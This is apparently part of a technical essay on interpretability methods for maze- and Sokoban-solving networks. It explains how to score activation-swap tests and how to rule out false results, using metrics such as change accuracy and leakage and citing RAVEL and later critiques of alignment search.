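Whether this is optimization depends on how much the network must do to evaluate its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network doesn't search in this sense, partly because they had found no coexisting plans. The later work found competing plans and a mechanism that chooses between them, but it is doubtful that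 this mechanism evaluates the plans. It favours plans that connect early and strongly, which usually leads to a good solution but is not the same as comparing outcomes.

The account of the network is also incomplete. The researchers can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. They also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. An algorithm that ranked plans only by their outcomes would switch plans only if the change affected those outcomes or the plans were tied.

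The network therefore fits the broad definition of a mesa-optimizer reasonably well, but the experiments don't establish that it optimizes an internal measure of value. They also test the planning more directly than the goal. To test the goal, a tester could copy a target square's entry in the target channels from one level into a base level where the same square is empty. If the network plans towards whatever these channels mark, a route should start growing backward from the empty square, and the agent might push a box there. The network rereads the board at every tick, so the tester would have to keep repeating the edit while the route grew.

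## Scoring the tests and ruling out false results

A full set of swaps gives thousands of comparisons between the network's move and the predicted one, and a single average hides much of what they contain. For swap *i*, let *b<sub>i</sub>* be the network's move on the unaltered base, *a<sub>i</sub>* the move the high-level model predicts after the swap, and *y<sub>i</sub>* the move the network makes. Let *F<sub>i</sub>* be the set of cells whose values the high-level model predicts will be the same with and without the swap. If # means "the number of", three useful scores are:

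interchange accuracy = #(*y<sub>i</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>*) / #(all swaps)

change accuracy = #(*y<sub>i</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>* and *a<sub>i</sub>* ≠ *b<sub>i</sub>*) / #(*a<sub>i</sub>* ≠ *b<sub>i</sub>*)

leakage = #(cells in *F<sub>i</sub>* whose decoded value changes) / #(cells in *F<sub>i</sub>*), with both counts added up over all swaps.

Change accuracy covers only the swaps that should alter the move. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 swaps should do so, and compare a network that ignores every swap with one that responds imperfectly:

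| | Ignores the swap | Responds imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 200 predicted changes | 0 | 150 |
| Correct among the 800 others | 800 | 600 |
| Interchange accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Change accuracy | 0% | 75% |

Interchange accuracy ranks the unresponsive network higher, but change accuracy can also mislead. A traveller in a corridor has only two possible steps, so any disturbance that stops it from taking the old step makes it take the predicted one. Junctions with three or four exits make a better test.

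The tester measures leakage by decoding the map with and without the swap at the same iteration. Immediately after a single-cell swap, every other cell should be unchanged. One sweep later, some neighbours should have changed, so *F<sub>i</sub>* no longer includes them. Decoders also make mistakes, and the same-map control shows how much apparent leakage those mistakes cause.

### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

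*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around the same two concerns, using facts that a language model can reproduce about cities, verbs and other things. To check whether a part of the model's activations stores a city's continent, a tester copies that part from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

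The Cause score is the share of swaps after which the targeted attribute takes the source's value. The Iso score (for "isolate") is the share of swaps after which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes. The benchmark's overall score is the average of the two.

With that average, a swap that changed nothing would score about 50%, because its Cause score would be about 0 and its Iso score about 1. On cities and other entities not used in the search, copying the model's whole vector scored 40.5%, and three of the seven methods for finding a smaller part also scored below 50%. The best method reached 60.1%. *SAEBench* (2025), a later benchmark, also averages the two scores. For a search map, it is better to report change accuracy and leakage separately.

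RAVEL measures isolation through the model's answers, without a decoder. A tester can do something similar in a maze by repeating the same swap with the traveller in different places. If the swap changes only cell 7 and the tester reads the move immediately afterwards, a traveller who isn't next to cell 7 should make its usual move.

On the benchmark, copying more directions generally raised the Cause score but lowered the Iso score. Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language, were hard to separate with all five methods that used labelled examples, so the difficulty probably lies in the model and not in the methods. Distances in neighbouring cells may be equally hard to separate, since they rise and fall together.

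### Results by cell and by distance

On an 8 × 8 board, the traveller has at most four neighbours. If the tester reads the move at once, at least 60 of the 64 single-cell swaps should leave it alone, so a network that ignores its map scores at least 93.75%. (The same network scores 87.5% in the eight-cell ring.)

Grouping the results by distance from the traveller avoids this. In value iteration, a value copied into a cell *d* steps away needs at least *d* − 1 sweeps to reach the traveller's neighbours, so each group has its own earliest reading time. The tester should report the number of predicted changes in each group, because 100% on three swaps is weak evidence. A score that falls with distance might mean the network stores accurate distances only near the traveller, or that later sweeps repaired the map before the copied value arrived. A separate score for each cell can reveal other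 problems, such as an alignment that fails along the border.

Sixty swaps in one maze are much weaker evidence than one swap in each of sixty mazes. Neighbouring open cells differ by at most one step in each finished map, so if both maps have the same walls, the changes that the swap makes to two neighbouring cells differ by at most two steps. The cells also share walls, runs and a decoder, so a quirk of one maze can affect all its results.

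A standard correction for grouped data estimates the cost. With *n* swaps, *m* per maze, and a correlation *ρ* between results from the same maze, the effective number of independent swaps is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With 60 swaps in each of 100 mazes and a correlation of 0.2 between swaps in the same maze, the 6,000 swaps give about as much information as 469 independent ones. For an accuracy of 90%, this raises the 95% margin of error from 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points. If the tester doesn't know the correlation, they can repeatedly draw whole mazes at random with replacement, recompute the score each time and see how much it varies. Rotated and reflected versions of a maze belong in the same group, so the 200 levels of each kind in the route-steering experiments by Bush and colleagues count as 25 groups.

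### How freely an alignment can fit

A learned alignment can score well because it found a variable or because it had enough freedom to fit the training swaps. For an 8 × 8 grid with 32 channels, the options differ enormously:

| Alignment | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| One direction shared by all cells | 32 |
| A separate direction for each cell, within its own position | 2,048 |
| 64 directions at right angles, anywhere in the layer | 128,992 |
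| A full rotation of the layer | 2,096,128 |

The first two counts include the length of each direction, though length doesn't affect a swap. The third applies when the tester swaps only one direction per cell. RAVEL uses this shortcut for distributed alignment search, learning only the directions it swaps instead of the full rotation.

One swap with four possible moves supplies at most two bits of information, so 10,000 training swaps supply at most 20,000 bits. That is plenty for fitting 32 numbers but very little for fitting two million. These counts are only a rough guide, since a search may not use all the freedom those numbers give it.

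As with a shared probe, the tester can learn a shared direction from swaps on half the cells and apply it to the other half. If the direction works there, its success on those cells can't come from memorising a solution for each one.

Every alignment also needs testing on new mazes. The tester should split the data by wall layout, not by pair, so that the same maze doesn't appear in both a training pair and a test pair. RAVEL has one split with unseen entities and another with unseen prompt wordings. The maze equivalents are unseen layouts, and familiar layouts with new positions for the traveller and the goal. A third set of mazes is useful for choosing the layer, because choosing it by test score tends to make a method look slightly better than it is. Huang and colleagues report each method's best test score among the model's 32 layers, so their scores are probably slightly high for every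 method.

### When the alignment does the search

Non-linear alignments have even more freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted alignments, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
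- Every layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

As a simplified example, suppose a layer of a maze-solving network holds only a scrambled copy of the maze image. A sufficiently flexible alignment can unscramble the image, compute the value map, insert the copied value for cell 7 and work out the new move. It can then choose activations that make the rest of the network output that move. This gives perfect interchange accuracy, even though the search happened in the alignment rather than in the network.

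Sutter and colleagues show that a computer can learn such alignments in practice. They used a small network that judges whether two pairs have the same relation, the task from the experiments on distributed alignment search. Accuracy dropped in the third layer with linear alignments, as in the earlier work, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear ones, so it no longer appeared to show where the network stores the relations. On an untrained network, the most complex alignment still scored above 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

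The same problem appeared in language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Non-linear alignments scored 100% on untrained models of every size. Linear alignments came close to perfect on the 410-million-parameter model only after it was fully trained.

An untrained network is therefore an essential control. The tester gives it the same architecture and mazes as the trained network, and runs the same alignment search. If the trained network scores 95% and the untrained one 80%, most of the score doesn't depend on the network having learned to search. Another control keeps the trained network but replaces the high-level model's predictions with arbitrary ones that follow a fixed rule. If the alignment search can fit those too, it is too flexible.

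The theorem guarantees only that an alignment exists, not that a search can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their alignment failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. But their other alignments worked on unseen test data, including those for untrained networks, so an ordinary held-out set isn't always enough to rule out a false result.

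Allowing only linear alignments removes the theorem's trivial matches, but it would miss a map that the network stores non-linearly. Linear alignments also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may contribute to the score. Sutter and colleagues see no general solution and recommend deciding case by case. For a search map, it makes sense to start with one shared direction and allow more freedom only if that fails, repeating each test on the untrained network.

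### Several perfect explanations

Even without such flexible alignments, a perfect score may not single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every option. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exactly one of A and B is true". They tested two algorithms for it:

- Check whether at least one input is true and whether they are not both true, then require both conditions.
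- Check for "A but not B" and "B but not A", then accept either.

Both algorithms reached perfect interchange accuracy. The researchers found 159 perfect alignments in total, even after leaving out any contained in a broader one. Among many networks trained on simple logical tasks, fewer than 2% had exactly one such alignment. The median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

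Some of this variety would be harmless in a maze. A whole-map variable and cell variables can both pass because the whole-map variable merges the cell variables, and a network may really keep several copies of its map. It would be more troubling if, for example, value iteration and breadth-first search both passed, because they are conflicting explanations of how the network reaches its answer.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation only needs to predict and control the network, so having several is no problem. If uniqueness matters, testers can add requirements, such as accounting for every part of the network or justifying leaving it out. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in their experiments. There might also be fewer valid explanations in larger networks trained on richer tasks. Training networks on up to four logical tasks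 at once reduced the number of valid explanations, but larger networks trained on one task had more.

Mazes offer more ways to tell algorithms apart than a network with two inputs and one output does. A false visited mark has a lasting effect in breadth-first search but not in value iteration, and decoding the map after every sweep adds a prediction to test for each cell. Each test can rule out some candidate algorithms, but none guarantees that only one remains.

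### The dispute over subspace patching

An alignment can also succeed by using a route through the network that is inactive in ordinary runs. Suppose one neuron holds a cell's distance, but later layers don't use it. A second neuron is zero in every ordinary run, but would affect later layers if it weren't. The two neurons hold (2, 0) in the base run and (6, 0) in the source run.

Copying either neuron alone has no effect. But copying the value along the diagonal direction, which gives both neurons equal weight, changes the base from (2, 0) to (4, 2). This activates the second neuron, which can then change the move. The diagonal direction therefore seems to carry the distance, even though the network never used either neuron to choose a step.

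Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). In one of their examples, a language model completed sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, and distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. The direction was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem than the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer, where later computations ignore many directions.

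Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They point out that the test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that later layers ignore and checks whether the effect shrinks. In a three-neuron example from Makelov et al.'s paper, this removes 80% of the effect of the one neuron that carries the signal. Wu and colleagues also note that the directions found in the feed-forward layers had an interchange accuracy of 0.0% to 4.2%, while the model solves 91.6% of the sentences. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

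The low accuracy weakens the evidence from the language model, but the arithmetic still holds. Which side is right depends partly on the aim, as Méloux and colleagues also observe. A direction that reliably steers the traveller is useful even if it works through an inactive route, but it isn't evidence that the network searches this way when left alone. The tester can check whether the swap gives later layers values they never receive in ordinary runs, such as the 2 in a neuron that is otherwise always zero.

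### Maps that no maze produces

Swaps often create such values even when the alignment is right. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping coordinates between ordinary states is guaranteed to give another ordinary state only if every combination of the coordinates' individual values already occurs.

Value maps are far from meeting this condition. In the eight-cell ring, each cell can have any distance from 0 to 4, so there are 5<sup>8</sup> = 390,625 combinations, but only eight are finished maps. Enough single-cell and group swaps will therefore create some off-distribution states, even in a network that stores every cell separately.

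The same reasoning applies to whole-map swaps if we treat the map as one coordinate and the walls and goal as another. Copying the whole map removes the conflict between cells but creates one between the map and the rest of the input.

Either conflict can produce a false success as well as a false failure. If the traveller avoids any cell with a strange value, raising a cell's distance will seem to work even if the traveller doesn't use that value as a distance.

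Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence from divergence that can mislead. Divergence is harmless for many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, or if those layers respond only to a feature that the swap doesn't change, such as a number's sign. It can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their constructed networks, an edit changes the answer from B to A as intended, but in one case it does so only by activating a neuron that is inactive for every natural input.

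An edit can also seem harmless in one setting and change the output in another. In a maze, a foreign value might not affect the move when the traveller is in one position but change it unexpectedly when the traveller is in another. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting any divergence that affects later layers' computations.

They measure divergence with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match another. The baseline for comparison is the distance between two sets of ordinary states. All three intervention methods they examined on language models produced altered states that diverged more than this baseline. They note that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

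They also trained alignments to keep altered states close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. On small artificial tasks, the resulting alignments worked better on new classes. But the method needs natural examples with the intended combination of values, and no maze provides one for most altered maps of the ring.

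### Sources that change few cells

Choosing the source carefully can avoid much of the conflict. In the ring, the source with its goal at cell 6 changes the distances of all eight cells. The source that keeps the base's goal and adds a wall at cell 2 changes only two of the seven remaining distances:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
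| Source | 5 | 6 | wall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Copying cell 1 raises its value from 2 to 6, above the 4 in cell 7. If the tester reads the move at once, a traveller on cell 0 should therefore step down instead of right. If the source's traveller is on cell 5, where it steps right, neither run steps down without the copying. Copying cells 0 and 1 together reproduces the source's map everywhere except at the new wall. The single-cell, group and whole-map swaps then create similar states, which makes differences between their results easier to interpret.

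This source doesn't remove every problem. In the base, cell 1 now has a 6 next to the 1 in cell 2. The activations at cell 1 may also encode the wall next door, so the traveller might turn away because of the wall rather than the distance. Copying only the direction that encodes the distance reduces that risk. In a larger maze, the tester can place the added wall further from the cells they plan to swap.

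Sorting the results by how strongly each copied value disagrees with its neighbours also helps explain low accuracy. If accuracy is high for small conflicts and falls for large ones, off-distribution states are a likely cause. If it is low throughout, it becomes more likely that the alignment is wrong or that the network has no cell variables. The swaps that check for general damage should create conflicts as large as those in the swaps being tested.

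### Choosing the next test

In the table below, a test passes if its change accuracy on unseen mazes is high and well above that of the untrained network. Single-cell swaps must also have low leakage.

| Whole map | Single cells | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The network has separate entries that it uses. The alignment may also do part of the work, or larger groups of cells may interact. | Swap random groups of cells, and decode the map after each sweep. |
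| Pass | Fail | The network may store only a goal label or mix several cells in each direction. It may also have cell variables but reject foreign values or keep extra copies. | Use a source with one added wall, then try one learned direction shared by all cells. |
| Fail | Pass | Changing many cells may trigger an interaction, or the copied map may contradict the goal or walls. The swap may also have moved the traveller's position. | Enlarge the group one cell at a time to find where it fails, and run the same-map control. |
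| Fail | Fail | The network may have no map or not use it. The tester may also have chosen the wrong layer or read the move after the network had repaired the map. | Repeat the swaps at earlier layers and read the move sooner, then remove the suspected map and see whether the network still solves mazes. |
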